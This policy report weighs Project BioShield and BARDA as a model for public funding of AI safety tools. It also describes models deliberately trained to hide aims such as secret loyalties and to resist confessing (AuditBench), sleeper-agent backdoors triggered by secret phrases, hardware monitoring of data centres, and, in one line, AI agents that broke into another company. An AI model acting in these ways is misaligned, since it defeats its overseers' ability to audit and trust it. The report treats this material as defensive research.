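# BARDA and Project BioShield as a model for funding AI safety tools

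## What BARDA and Project BioShield are and why they were created

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is an agency of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It pays private companies to finish, test and manufacture medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests or devices for use against epidemics or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Congress created BARDA in 2006 to concentrate on late-stage development, manufacturing and purchase, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Project BioShield, which BARDA now manages, began in 2004. It allows the government to sign a contract to buy a countermeasure years before anyone has finished developing it. The purchases go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines and supplies for emergencies.

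Together, BARDA and Project BioShield are a way to get companies to make things that the public may one day need badly but that hardly anyone buys in an ordinary year. AI safety tools (software, hardware or methods made to find, prevent or limit harm from AI systems) may or may not be of that kind. Whether a similar programme could help produce them depends a good deal on the problem BARDA and BioShield were meant to solve.

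### A market with one uncertain customer

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress and the Bush administration asked why the country had so few treatments for diseases such as inhaled anthrax and smallpox. Drug industry representatives blamed the lack of a market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), they argued that these diseases occur so rarely that a company sees little reason to invest the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to bring a new treatment to market. In most years, almost nobody would take a treatment for inhaled anthrax, and smallpox no longer occurs in nature.

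The industry had an interest in this account, because the usual remedy for a missing market is public money. But people who have managed that funding describe the problem in much the same way. In Statecraft's *How to Invest Federal Funds Like a VC*, Sandeep Patel, who directed BARDA's innovation division from 2020 to 2024, used the Ebola vaccine as an example. Ebola outbreaks are unpredictable, routine healthcare does not encounter the disease, and there is no reimbursement system for treating it, so the entire market is whatever governments choose to pay.

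Companies may be willing to develop products for a single customer, as arms manufacturers are, but before 2004 the government had not promised to buy anything. A developer could not know whether the government would want its product for the stockpile, or at what price, until long after paying to develop it.

*Project BioShield* (Gottron, 2011), an earlier report for Congress, distinguishes two risks that a developer faces. Development risk is the chance that a product fails in testing, and market risk is the chance that it works but does not sell. Drug companies routinely accept development risk because sales of successful drugs cover the cost of failed ones. A firm developing a countermeasure took the same development risk but might not profit even if the product worked.

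Some countermeasures did have ordinary customers. Neupogen and Leukine, two drugs that stimulate the growth of blood cells, already had approval for other uses from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. When the government bought them in 2013 to treat radiation sickness, they were not yet approved for that use. Patel describes a similar gap for products that are already on the market but have not necessarily been tested for a health emergency. So sometimes the missing market was for evidence about a product that was already on sale.

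### From the anthrax letters to the 2006 law

The United States already had an emergency store of medicines in 2001, then called the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile. According to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2026), the branch of the health department that contains BARDA, the stockpile had its first real mobilisation on September 11, when supplies reached New York within seven hours. A few weeks later someone sent anthrax through the mail, and the stockpile had to get antibiotics to communities across the country. The stockpile could deliver supplies quickly, but only those that had already been made.

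President Bush proposed Project BioShield in his 2003 State of the Union address and signed the Project BioShield Act on 21 July 2004. Congress had already set aside $5.593 billion to buy medical countermeasures over the ten years to 2013. The Act allowed the health secretary to contract for a countermeasure up to eight years before its expected delivery (Congress extended this to ten years in 2013) if the Department of Homeland Security had formally found that the agent it targeted was a material threat. The contract stated how much the government would buy and what it would pay.

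That addressed market risk but not development risk. Gottron explains that the department could originally pay a company only when it delivered a substantial portion of the order. The law also reserved the BioShield account for purchases, so officials could not use it for development grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, paid for basic science. After basic science, a company still had to run clinical trials, which Patel calls the most capital-intensive stage, and scale up production before it could deliver. ASPR uses the common phrase "valley of death" for this period, when federal research money has ended and sales revenue has not begun. A firm with a BioShield contract had a buyer for its finished product, but it still had to find its own money to complete development.

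In November 2004 the department awarded the first BioShield contract, ordering 75 million doses of a new type of anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $879 million, with delivery due within three years. It terminated the contract in December 2006 because VaxGen had missed a milestone. The company kept about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades that the department required. Payment on delivery had protected almost all of the public money, but the country still had no new vaccine. We can't tell from one case whether earlier payments would have saved the project, since a vaccine can fail for scientific reasons even when it is well funded.

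Dissatisfaction with BioShield predated the cancellation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, written in 2007, lists six bills to improve BioShield that members had introduced in the same Congress, and describes mounting criticism of the lack of visible progress on major targets. Losing the largest contract intensified the criticism. In December 2006 Congress attached its BioShield changes to a broader bill on public health emergencies, which also reflected members' worries about the response to Hurricane Katrina and a possible influenza pandemic. Bush signed the bill on 19 December.

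The new law created BARDA to support advanced development directly, the costly stage between a promising prototype and an approved product that a factory can make. The department could now pay up to half of a BioShield contract's value at agreed milestones before delivery, and the company would not have to return the money if the product never arrived. The law also let the health secretary hold meetings and make agreements with several developers at once that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, provided the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission approved beforehand.

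In *Project Bioshield 2006-2016*, Larsen (2021), who formerly worked at BARDA, describes the change in terms of pull and push incentives. A pull incentive rewards only successful research, in this case through a guaranteed return. A push incentive subsidises development before anyone knows whether the product will work. Larsen calls the early programme "all pull, no push" and argues that such a programme needs both.

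### Development contracts and purchase contracts

BARDA can offer a company development contracts and purchase contracts. A development contract pays for specified work, often over several years, and BARDA typically uses it for products that it considers too immature for a purchase contract. The U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* section defines qualifying work as activities that come mainly after basic research and preclinical development, and that relate to making the product on a commercial scale in a form the regulator will accept. These activities include testing for approval, designing animal models for such tests, extending shelf life, and building spare factory capacity for an emergency.

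According to Patel, BARDA limits its financial risk under these contracts by committing a relatively small amount at the start and deciding at each stage whether the results justify more. The contracts also give the company a point at which it can stop. A development contract does not commit the government to buying the product.

A Project BioShield purchase contract does contain that commitment. It fixes a quantity and a price, and the developer collects the full sum only if it delivers. Because the developer can still look for other customers, the contract sets a minimum value for a successful product but no maximum.

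In practice the two kinds of contract overlap, so the BioShield budget does not pay only for finished products. The 2013 law that extended the planning period to ten years also stated explicitly that purchase contracts could cover development costs, and more than half the money in two contracts awarded that September was for development. The department committed $37 million for Leukine, including about $22 million for late-stage development. It committed $58 million for midazolam, a drug for seizures caused by nerve agents, and $30 million of that was for the same purpose. ASPR's *Project Bioshield* page now describes the programme's funds as available for advanced research, clinical development and manufacture as well as procurement.

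### One drug from the laboratory to the stockpile

The anthrax drug Anthim is an example of how the funding works. Anthim (obiltoxaximab), developed by the New Jersey company Elusys Therapeutics, is an antibody that neutralises the toxins released by anthrax bacteria. Doctors can use it together with antibiotics, which attack the bacteria themselves.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, funded the early research, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Acquisition augments anthrax treatments currently stockpiled* (2018). BARDA then paid for advanced development. Technology Networks' *BARDA Awards up to $143 Million for Advanced Development* describes one BARDA contract, which began with a $16.8 million base year and would grow only if the government chose to continue. By then, Elusys had used BARDA funds and private capital to manufacture the drug,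 run two early safety trials in people and conduct numerous animal studies. The government had not committed to buying the drug but could choose to if the FDA licensed it. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that BARDA's authorised development funding eventually reached $195 million under two contracts, and that Elusys was also working on a freeze-dried version that might last longer in storage.

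The FDA approved Anthim in March 2016. Project BioShield paid for the first delivery to the stockpile that year, and payments followed shipments. Elusys Therapeutics (2017) announced that it had received $8 million for the first delivery and $16.35 million for the second, under a $45 million purchase contract. In April 2018 the department announced a further $25.2 million purchase. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Elusys Therapeutics Finalizes HHS Contract to Deliver ANTHIM* describes a later supply contract with a base period worth $50 million and options for more.

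Anthim's funding last changed in fiscal year 2025, when it moved from Project BioShield to the stockpile's own budget. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the stockpile will need $367.5 million for the drug between 2026 and 2029, mainly because stored doses expire. That is nearly twice what BARDA spent on developing the drug, though Congress has not granted the full sum.

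Anthim's development funding was also far larger than any one of those purchase sums. The balance was different for other products, such as raxibacumab, another anthrax antibody. By 2014 the department had committed $530 million through BioShield for 125,000 doses of it. A firm deciding whether to enter this business would find no standard ratio of development funding to purchase money.

A product does not move along this line automatically. ASPR writes that BARDA "may" continue with the most promising candidates from NIH, and that "certain" products may pass from BioShield to the stockpile after FDA approval. Sometimes NIH itself takes a candidate to the FDA. Each transfer needs a new decision and money from a different budget. This helps explain Patel's remark, about research funding generally, that recipients most often ask what happens next if they succeed and whether there is more money.

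### The size of the programme in 2026

ASPR's final operating plan for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, allots $1,050 million to BARDA, $850 million to Project BioShield and $1,000 million to the Strategic National Stockpile. These sums are up slightly from $1,015 million, $825 million and $980 million the year before. The BARDA line covers only part of what BARDA spends, because BARDA also manages BioShield and receives money for pandemic influenza, which has a separate line of about $308 million. The BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza lines total roughly $2.2 billion.

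Earlier-stage research costs more than any of these. ASPR estimates that NIH spent about $2.9 billion on countermeasures in fiscal year 2025, but warns that its method for calculating NIH figures overestimates the relevant work. The health department had $6.7 billion that year for all countermeasure work, from basic research and regulation to storage.

By March 2026 BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals, licences and clearances, up from 86 in January 2024. ASPR lists 29 projects that BioShield has supported and 23 products it has added to the stockpile. These figures are good evidence that companies will do this work when the government pays for it, but much weaker evidence about how much the products protect the country. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2014 that it was difficult to determine how much safer BioShield had made the nation, and that some in Congress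 might see the absence since 2001 of the kind of terrorist attack BioShield prepares for as a reason to stop funding it.

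## Whether AI safety tools lack buyers as medical countermeasures do

Project BioShield was meant to provide a buyer for medical countermeasures that lacked one. AI companies already pay for some safety tools because the tools help their products sell better. Other tools would help the companies, but much of the benefit would go to the public, so companies have reason to spend too little on them. A third group of tools is for checking up on AI companies, and the companies may not want these at all.

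### What companies pay for without help

Kraprayoon (2025) writes in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that the market is likely to fix failures that hurt companies' income, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes, because customers demand it and the companies might be liable. Companies also need good security to sell to large businesses and regulated industries.

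By that reasoning, tests of whether a model answers reliably and filters that block dangerous requests already have a market. If the government promised to buy them, it would mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway.

Kraprayoon expects gaps elsewhere, for reasons that differ by area. Finding out why larger models develop unexpected abilities takes expensive basic research that earns little in the short run. Protecting AI infrastructure from hostile governments will probably take years of development, and companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of future demand. When many AI agents (models that act on their own) interact and cause damage, it may be unclear who is liable, so perhaps nobody will manage the risk.

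A company can want a safety tool and still buy too little of it. If thieves stole its AI model, for example, the company would lose a valuable asset, so it will pay for protection up to roughly the value of that loss. If the thieves then used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear the further damage. Unless a court is likely to make the company pay for that damage too, the company has little commercial reason to spend money preventing it.

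Independent verification is even harder to sell to an AI company. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank that publishes proposals for AI projects it thinks the market will neglect. According to its *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an outside evaluation is cumbersome and expensive, and the developer may have to give the auditor its most valuable property, the model itself. Companies would presumably be less reluctant if an auditor could check a model without seeing any secrets. But the auditor might still find something embarrassing, and a better tool makes that more likely.

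### Example A: a device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running

Two tools are useful test cases because neither is an ordinary commercial product. Example A is a device that lets an outside inspector verify what the chips in a data centre are running.

In the design IFP published, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Data going in and out of the chip passes through the second processor, so it can produce cryptographic evidence of what the chip has done. It might prove how much computing power a company used to train a model, or that the model passed a safety test, without revealing the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and disables the chip.

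*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps outside the chips, on every wire that carries information between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short fingerprints of the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matches the fingerprints, and have a secure facility check it for forbidden work. This is meant to make it infeasible for an operator to run something secretly and get the results out.

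IFP thinks many businesses would want example A. With it, developers could make credible claims about their models, data centre operators could prove that nobody had tampered with a customer's work, and customers could confirm they were getting the model they had paid for. IFP compares the device to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had travelled. But it also predicts that "market participants are unlikely to develop" such devices "on their own", because no firm in the industry has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives.

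These two claims are in some tension. If customers would pay extra for verified models, a chipmaker that offered the device ought to profit from it. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that the device becomes valuable only once chipmakers, data centre operators and AI developers adopt a common standard, which none of them can establish alone. That would fit IFP's proposal for a three-year research programme, costing around $30 million, to build a mature prototype and push the industry to agree on standards. Companies would then finish the product themselves, and IFP does not ask the government to buy any devices.

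Governments might also buy AI safety tools to verify compliance with international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for agreements to limit dangerous AI development. Four include verification devices, both on the chips and outside them. A state that signed such an agreement would want evidence that data centres in a rival country were complying, and it would be unwise to rely on the operators' word. The operators would install the devices because their government required it.

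In this second use, example A is much like an anthrax drug. Governments are the main customers for both, and their demand depends on an event that may never happen, which is an attack for the drug and the signing of an agreement for the device. A company that invested in the device now would face the market risk that BioShield was meant to remove.

The case for paying early is stronger for verification tools than for medical countermeasures, because having the tools could increase demand for them. Stockpiling an anthrax drug does not make an anthrax attack more likely, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that reliable verification would make an agreement easier to adopt, because permitted work could continue and monitoring would cost less. States may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot check, while companies decline to build verification tools until states have signed.

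Human inspectors are also a substitute for example A. Seven of the eight proposals rely on them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A government that bought example A would therefore be paying for an improvement on inspectors, whereas someone with inhaled anthrax and no effective drug has no comparable fallback.

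### Example B: a method that shows whether a model has hidden aims

Example B is a method for finding out whether an AI model is pursuing a goal that it hides from its developers and users. It would be mostly software and would work on the model itself.

Researchers have begun to test tools for uncovering hidden behaviour in AI models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty in international politics, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%.

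Results varied widely between models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also been given the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better. Still, example B is at an earlier stage than the products BARDA usually supports.

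Ten of the eleven people who wrote *AuditBench* were Anthropic employees or members of its fellowship programme, which is some evidence that an AI company will pay for this kind of research. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* reported in August 2025 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written 80% of the company's own coding tool. A developer that relies on its model that much has good reason to fund such research, because it would be among the first harmed if the model had hidden aims.

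But a company that pays for such research captures only part of its value. *AuditBench* released its models and software for anyone to use, including Anthropic's competitors, which is good for safety but not a way to make money. A drug company can charge for every dose, while a published method for auditing models costs almost nothing to copy.

IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* takes a gloomier view of company motives. It covers a problem close to example B, in which models behave normally until a secret phrase or accidental condition triggers harmful behaviour. IFP argues that nobody working on the problem has both the motivation and the resources to solve it. AI companies are racing to make more capable systems and have resisted demands for stronger security, often because the necessary tools do not exist. They also have too few experts for each company to build the tools separately.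 IFP proposes a $250 million government pilot in which some teams would attack AI systems and others would develop defences.

The case for a shared effort is only partly convincing, because a company's interest in example B depends on who uses it. A developer has good reason to want to find its own model's hidden aims before release, but less reason to want a regulator or a journalist to find them first.

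### Who pays now

The companies do much of the work on example B and similar problems. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's own teams are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are better placed to explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. It gives no figure for OpenAI's internal spending, which makes it hard to judge whether companies spend enough. This division of labour also leaves a gap, because an outsider who wants to develop an auditing tool needs the kind of access that OpenAI describes as a company's advantage.

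Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, March 2025) estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities worldwide spent less than $400 million a year on alignment (broadly, keeping powerful AI systems under control). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026, more than in all of 2025. Coefficient's categories are broader than Fox's, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but arguments from 2025 that the field is severely short of money are out of date. These include IFP's claim that nonprofit research groups are too poor to work on hidden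 behaviour.

Other donors are smaller or newer. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, at around $30–40 million a year across about 100 grants. Tallinn's priorities include "hardware-level AI controls", which makes the fund a good fit for example A, but IFP's $30 million hardware programme would take most of a year's grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has much more money. IFP reported in January 2026 that the foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as model safety.

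A shortage of staff now limits Coefficient's grantmaking. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its grantmakers write that they have received no good applications to fill some critical gaps. They have to work out what is missing and recruit people to build it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. A purchase guarantee might help, since it gives companies a reason to come forward without a grantmaker having to find them. The government would still need people who could specify what to buy.

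Philanthropy is also an unsteady source of money for scrutinising AI companies, because much of it comes from AI wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects that wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Stan worries that independent scrutiny will come to depend on the share prices of the companies being scrutinised. Anthropic had listed by late November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted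 relayed an estimate that such a fall had a 10% chance of happening, but would have guessed higher.

The US government spends little by comparison. Its main body for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, puts NIST's last appropriation at $1.85 billion. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. BARDA's main budget line is about a hundred times as large as CAISI's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

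CAISI's funding is limited, and IFP also doubts that it has the remit or structure to develop new security tools on a large scale, as opposed to evaluating models. IFP gives more credit to TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, for "addressing exactly the right problem", but considers it too small and too distant from the companies that make the leading models.

Britain has come closer to a public programme for alignment research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Some recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. The institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers, alongside governments and charities. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about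 £5.6 million), equal to roughly a fifth of the first-round awards.

The Alignment Project funds work in subjects as varied as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, so it could well pay for the ideas behind example B. It is much less suited to turning them into finished products. Its usual maximum grant is less than a twentieth of what IFP thinks a prototype of example A would cost. Applications have closed, and the AI Security Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

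All of this is push funding, in Larsen's terms, and none of these grants commits a funder to buying the finished tool. But Kraprayoon suggests advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, for problems with clear technical milestones. Kraprayoon's example is a secure computing environment for training large models.

### Why rich companies might still spend too little

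In *Preparing for Launch*, IFP argues that AI will bring "risks that industry is poorly incentivized to solve". An AI agent that writes software can also search for weaknesses in a power grid, and a model that speeds up medical research could help someone engineer a biological weapon. IFP accepts that companies have some reason to prevent such misuse, but argues that nothing guarantees defences will improve as fast as means of attack. In the worst case, the public would suffer so much more harm than the company that the company's own incentives to prevent it would be far too weak.

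This market failure differs from the one behind BioShield, where a useful product against anthrax had no customers. IFP argues that AI companies have plenty of customers, but that those customers do not pay to protect everyone else. A promise to buy directly addresses a lack of customers. To address the lack of payment for protecting others, a government could also make companies liable for the harm or require them to pay for prevention.

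An obvious objection to IFP is that AI companies, unlike a small company developing an anthrax vaccine, are rich, create the risk themselves, and need safe products to sell. They are certainly rich. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charitable purposes, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own equity. Pillai, in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, values the 5% at $48 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth nearly $1 trillion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

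However, AI companies' wealth matters less than it seems to. Rich drug companies could have afforded anthrax research in 2001, but they mostly stayed away because they expected a poor return. AI companies create the risk, which is a strong reason to think they ought to pay, but it does not show that they will.

AI companies need safe products, which gives them a convincing reason to buy tools that address dangers their customers can see and care about. The reason is weaker when the harm would fall on people other than their customers. Companies could even have a reason to avoid tools for independent verification, since they can benefit from appearing safe without giving outsiders the means to check.

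### Which tools resemble countermeasures

Companies need filters and reliability tests every day to sell their products. These tools therefore differ from medical countermeasures, and a guaranteed government purchase would add little.

Example A is the closest match to medical countermeasures when it is used to verify an international agreement. Governments would then be almost the only buyers, they might never want the device, and someone would have to develop it well before they did. The match is much looser if, as IFP believes, businesses want the device for their own purposes. A prototype and a common standard might then be enough, without a government promise to buy anything. Nobody has yet shown which of the two markets is larger.

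Example B has eager users inside the AI companies, so it does not lack buyers as an anthrax drug does. It is more like Neupogen and Leukine, which already had ordinary patients but lacked approval for use in an emergency. Similarly, an AI company may pay for a method that finds hidden aims but not for a demonstration that would convince people outside the company. Public money could pay for that demonstration, and for research that each company would otherwise leave to the others.

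Protection against hostile governments falls between the two examples. AI companies will buy some security to keep their models from being stolen, but the public has more at stake than they do. A government could reasonably pay for the extra protection if it could tell what the companies would have bought on their own.

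## How an official threat finding opens the way to a purchase

Before officials can use Project BioShield to buy a drug, the Homeland Security Secretary must make a material threat determination, a formal finding that a particular agent (a germ, toxin, chemical or source of radiation) threatens the US population enough to affect national security. Several more decisions, most of them made by the Health Secretary, come between that finding and a contract. An AI programme on the same model would need a similar finding, and it is not obvious what officials would name as the threat.

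### From a threat to a contract

Section 247d–6b of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. Congress last amended it in December 2022, and the text as of January 2026 has the same tests.

The process begins with the Homeland Security Secretary, who assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents "on an ongoing basis" and decides which are material threats. The Secretary must consult the Health Secretary and use all relevant intelligence the department is entitled to, however secret.

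The Health Secretary then assesses how exposure to each of those agents would affect public health and decides which ones the country needs countermeasures against. In principle, the Secretary could decide that an agent already found to be a security threat doesn't need one, for example if no drug could act quickly enough to help.

Next, the Health Secretary assesses which products are available and appropriate. If the right product does not exist, the two secretaries may, but need not, ask the President to approve a public call for it. The call sets out roughly how many doses the government would buy, at what price, and how safe and effective the product must be. It also commits the secretaries to make BioShield money available, if Congress has supplied it, for the first product that meets the conditions.

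A product must then qualify, either because the FDA has already approved it or because the Health Secretary judges that the data support "a reasonable conclusion" that it will qualify for approval within ten years. Products with an emergency-use authorisation have a separate route.

Before choosing a product for the stockpile, the Health Secretary must also determine how much of it the country needs, whether manufacturers can deliver that much within ten years, and whether the product has a significant commercial market. The Secretary can still buy a product that has such a market, so BioShield could pay for Neupogen and Leukine, which were already sold for ordinary medical use.

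Finally, the Secretary must notify four congressional committees of the decision to spend BioShield money and explain why the health department rejected any other suppliers it considered. The department does not need the committees' consent, and can then negotiate the contract. Until Congress removed the requirement in 2016, the President had to approve each purchase on the joint recommendation of the two secretaries. The President now approves only the optional calls for new products.

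### Threats that did not lead to a purchase

Under the Code, the department "may" buy a qualifying countermeasure with BioShield money, but it does not have to, even after Homeland Security has named a threat. The process can stop at any step.

In January 2014, the list of material threats had 14 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two were chemical (cyanides and volatile nerve agents), and one covered all radiological and nuclear agents. The other 11 were biological: the bacteria that cause anthrax, glanders, melioidosis, tularemia, typhus and plague; the Ebola, Marburg, Junin and smallpox viruses; and the toxins that cause botulism.

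By June 2014, ten years after BioShield began, the department had awarded contracts for 12 products. These covered only five of the 14 entries: anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxins, nerve agents, and radiological and nuclear agents. Some of the other nine may not have needed a BioShield contract, since ordinary antibiotics can treat plague and tularemia. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the government still lacked countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most threatening.

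The first four threats that Homeland Security named were anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear devices. BioShield bought products against all four, but by 2014 it had bought products against only one of the ten threats named later. Perhaps officials named the worst threats first. Either way, a company developing a product against one of the later threats would have been unwise to treat the official finding as a promise of sales.

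### How agencies choose among threats

An interagency body, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), ranks the threats on the list. The health department set it up in 2006, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. It brings together the agencies that research, develop, regulate, buy and store countermeasures, along with others such as the defence, veterans' and agriculture departments.

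ASPR (2026) describes how PHEMCE picks its priorities. Homeland Security works with the intelligence agencies to assess deliberate attacks, while specialists in human and animal health consider where a new disease might emerge. PHEMCE combines these assessments with estimates of how likely each threat is to cause a public health emergency. It then designates the greatest risks to national security as priority threats. PHEMCE can therefore plan for natural outbreaks, but BioShield purchases generally still depend on Homeland Security's list.

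PHEMCE also publishes a strategy and a multiyear budget, partly so that companies can see what the government is likely to want. The latest budget proposes $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029, while flat funding would provide only $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The agencies have an obvious interest in a high estimate of their needs. But if they are even roughly right, flat funding would force them to leave out a large part of the plan, and a company can't tell from the total which part.

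Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the budget contains no cohesive action plan. He thinks responsibility is spread too widely among agencies with competing interests for the government to set clear priorities. A 2021 review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had already found that PHEMCE's practices were not fully scientific, justifiable, transparent, adaptive or accountable, according to IFP's *Preparing for Pandemic Preparedness Legislation* (2023). IFP recommended an outside advisory committee of up to 20 experts.

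An AI programme would have the same problem. Officials could name several serious AI threats without deciding which deserved money first, and companies would still not know what to build.

### Is the list out of date?

The list has changed slowly. A PHEMCE plan published in April 2007 covered twelve biological agents, volatile nerve agents, and radiological and nuclear threats (Federal Register, 2007). The 2014 list also covers twelve biological agents if drug-resistant anthrax is counted separately, and the only obvious addition is cyanides.

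Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity argue in rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* that the list is narrow and outdated, and that Homeland Security has been "sluggish" about adding to it. They write that the law therefore ties up hundreds of millions of dollars a year in products that may not address future threats.

A list can rightly stay the same when the threats do, and anthrax is as dangerous as it was in 2007. The list's omissions are a more serious worry, because an attacker could use an engineered pathogen that nobody has named, and AI may make this easier. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function, and most commercial screening programs failed to recognise the DNA encoding them. Homeland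 Security can add an agent at any time, but a company that starts work only then may need years to produce a drug.

Swett and Aman Patel also criticise the "one bug, one drug" approach, in which each threat gets its own new and expensive development project. They want the government to support air filters, better respirators and ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms, all of which could work against many diseases at once.

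The threat list is only partly responsible for this habit. A drug that works against several diseases can qualify for BioShield if one of them is on the list, but products aimed entirely at unlisted or unknown threats are excluded. ASPR writes that it already balances products that work against many threats with more targeted ones.

### Loosening the link, or keeping it

Swett and Aman Patel want Congress to let BioShield pay for countermeasures against agents that Homeland Security has not named. They compare BioShield with DARPA, the US military's research agency, which began with a focus on space and later helped produce stealth aircraft and mRNA technology. They think DARPA might have missed these inventions if the law had confined it to threats from space.

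The comparison with DARPA fits research better than purchasing, because DARPA can explore ideas that may come to nothing, whereas BioShield signs contracts for large quantities of a specific product. Blueprint Biosecurity also exists to promote the kinds of technology that a looser rule might help. Its argument may still be right, but an agency with a looser rule would hear similar arguments from many other organisations.

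IFP proposes a milder change. Homeland Security would still name threats, but the Health Secretary could respond to them with "prevention, or response capabilities that can be applied to any biological threat". A finding about plague could then lead to a tool that also worked against unforeseen diseases.

Neither change would achieve everything its supporters want, because the Code separately defines a BioShield countermeasure as a drug, a biological product or a medical device, and IFP's draft does not change that definition. An air filter that did not count as a medical device would still not qualify, even if the threat list changed.

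There is a good case for keeping some link between threat findings and purchases. The health department spends the money, but a different department decides which threats are serious enough to justify spending it. Without that check, the health department could justify almost any purchase by pointing to an unknown future disease, and companies with products to sell would encourage it to do so. Companies can also use the annual list to see which problems the government might pay to solve, though it can be a weak guide, since nine entries had no contracts in 2014.

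A reasonable compromise would be to keep requiring the finding for large purchases of specific products, but set aside a limited share of the money for general-purpose tools. Congress may soon have a chance to consider such a change. The core authorities of the preparedness law expired in 2023, and a bipartisan bill to renew them appeared in November, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

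### AI threat warnings

The Homeland Security Secretary could not add AI to the existing list without a new law from Congress. An AI model is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and most AI safety tools are not medical products.

The closest published proposal, though it is for something different, is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It proposes enlarging CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, into "CAISI+", which would cost $67–155 million a year to run. Its director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risks and could issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the National Security Council's emergency channels, put assessments in the President's daily intelligence briefing, and call urgent meetings of senior security officials. CAISI+ would test AI models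 on its own highly secure computers, so its warnings would not have to rely entirely on what companies reported.

These warnings are for a small group of officials who might have to act within hours in an emergency. The memo does not connect the warnings to any purchase. CAISI+ would pay for safety research whether or not it had issued a warning.

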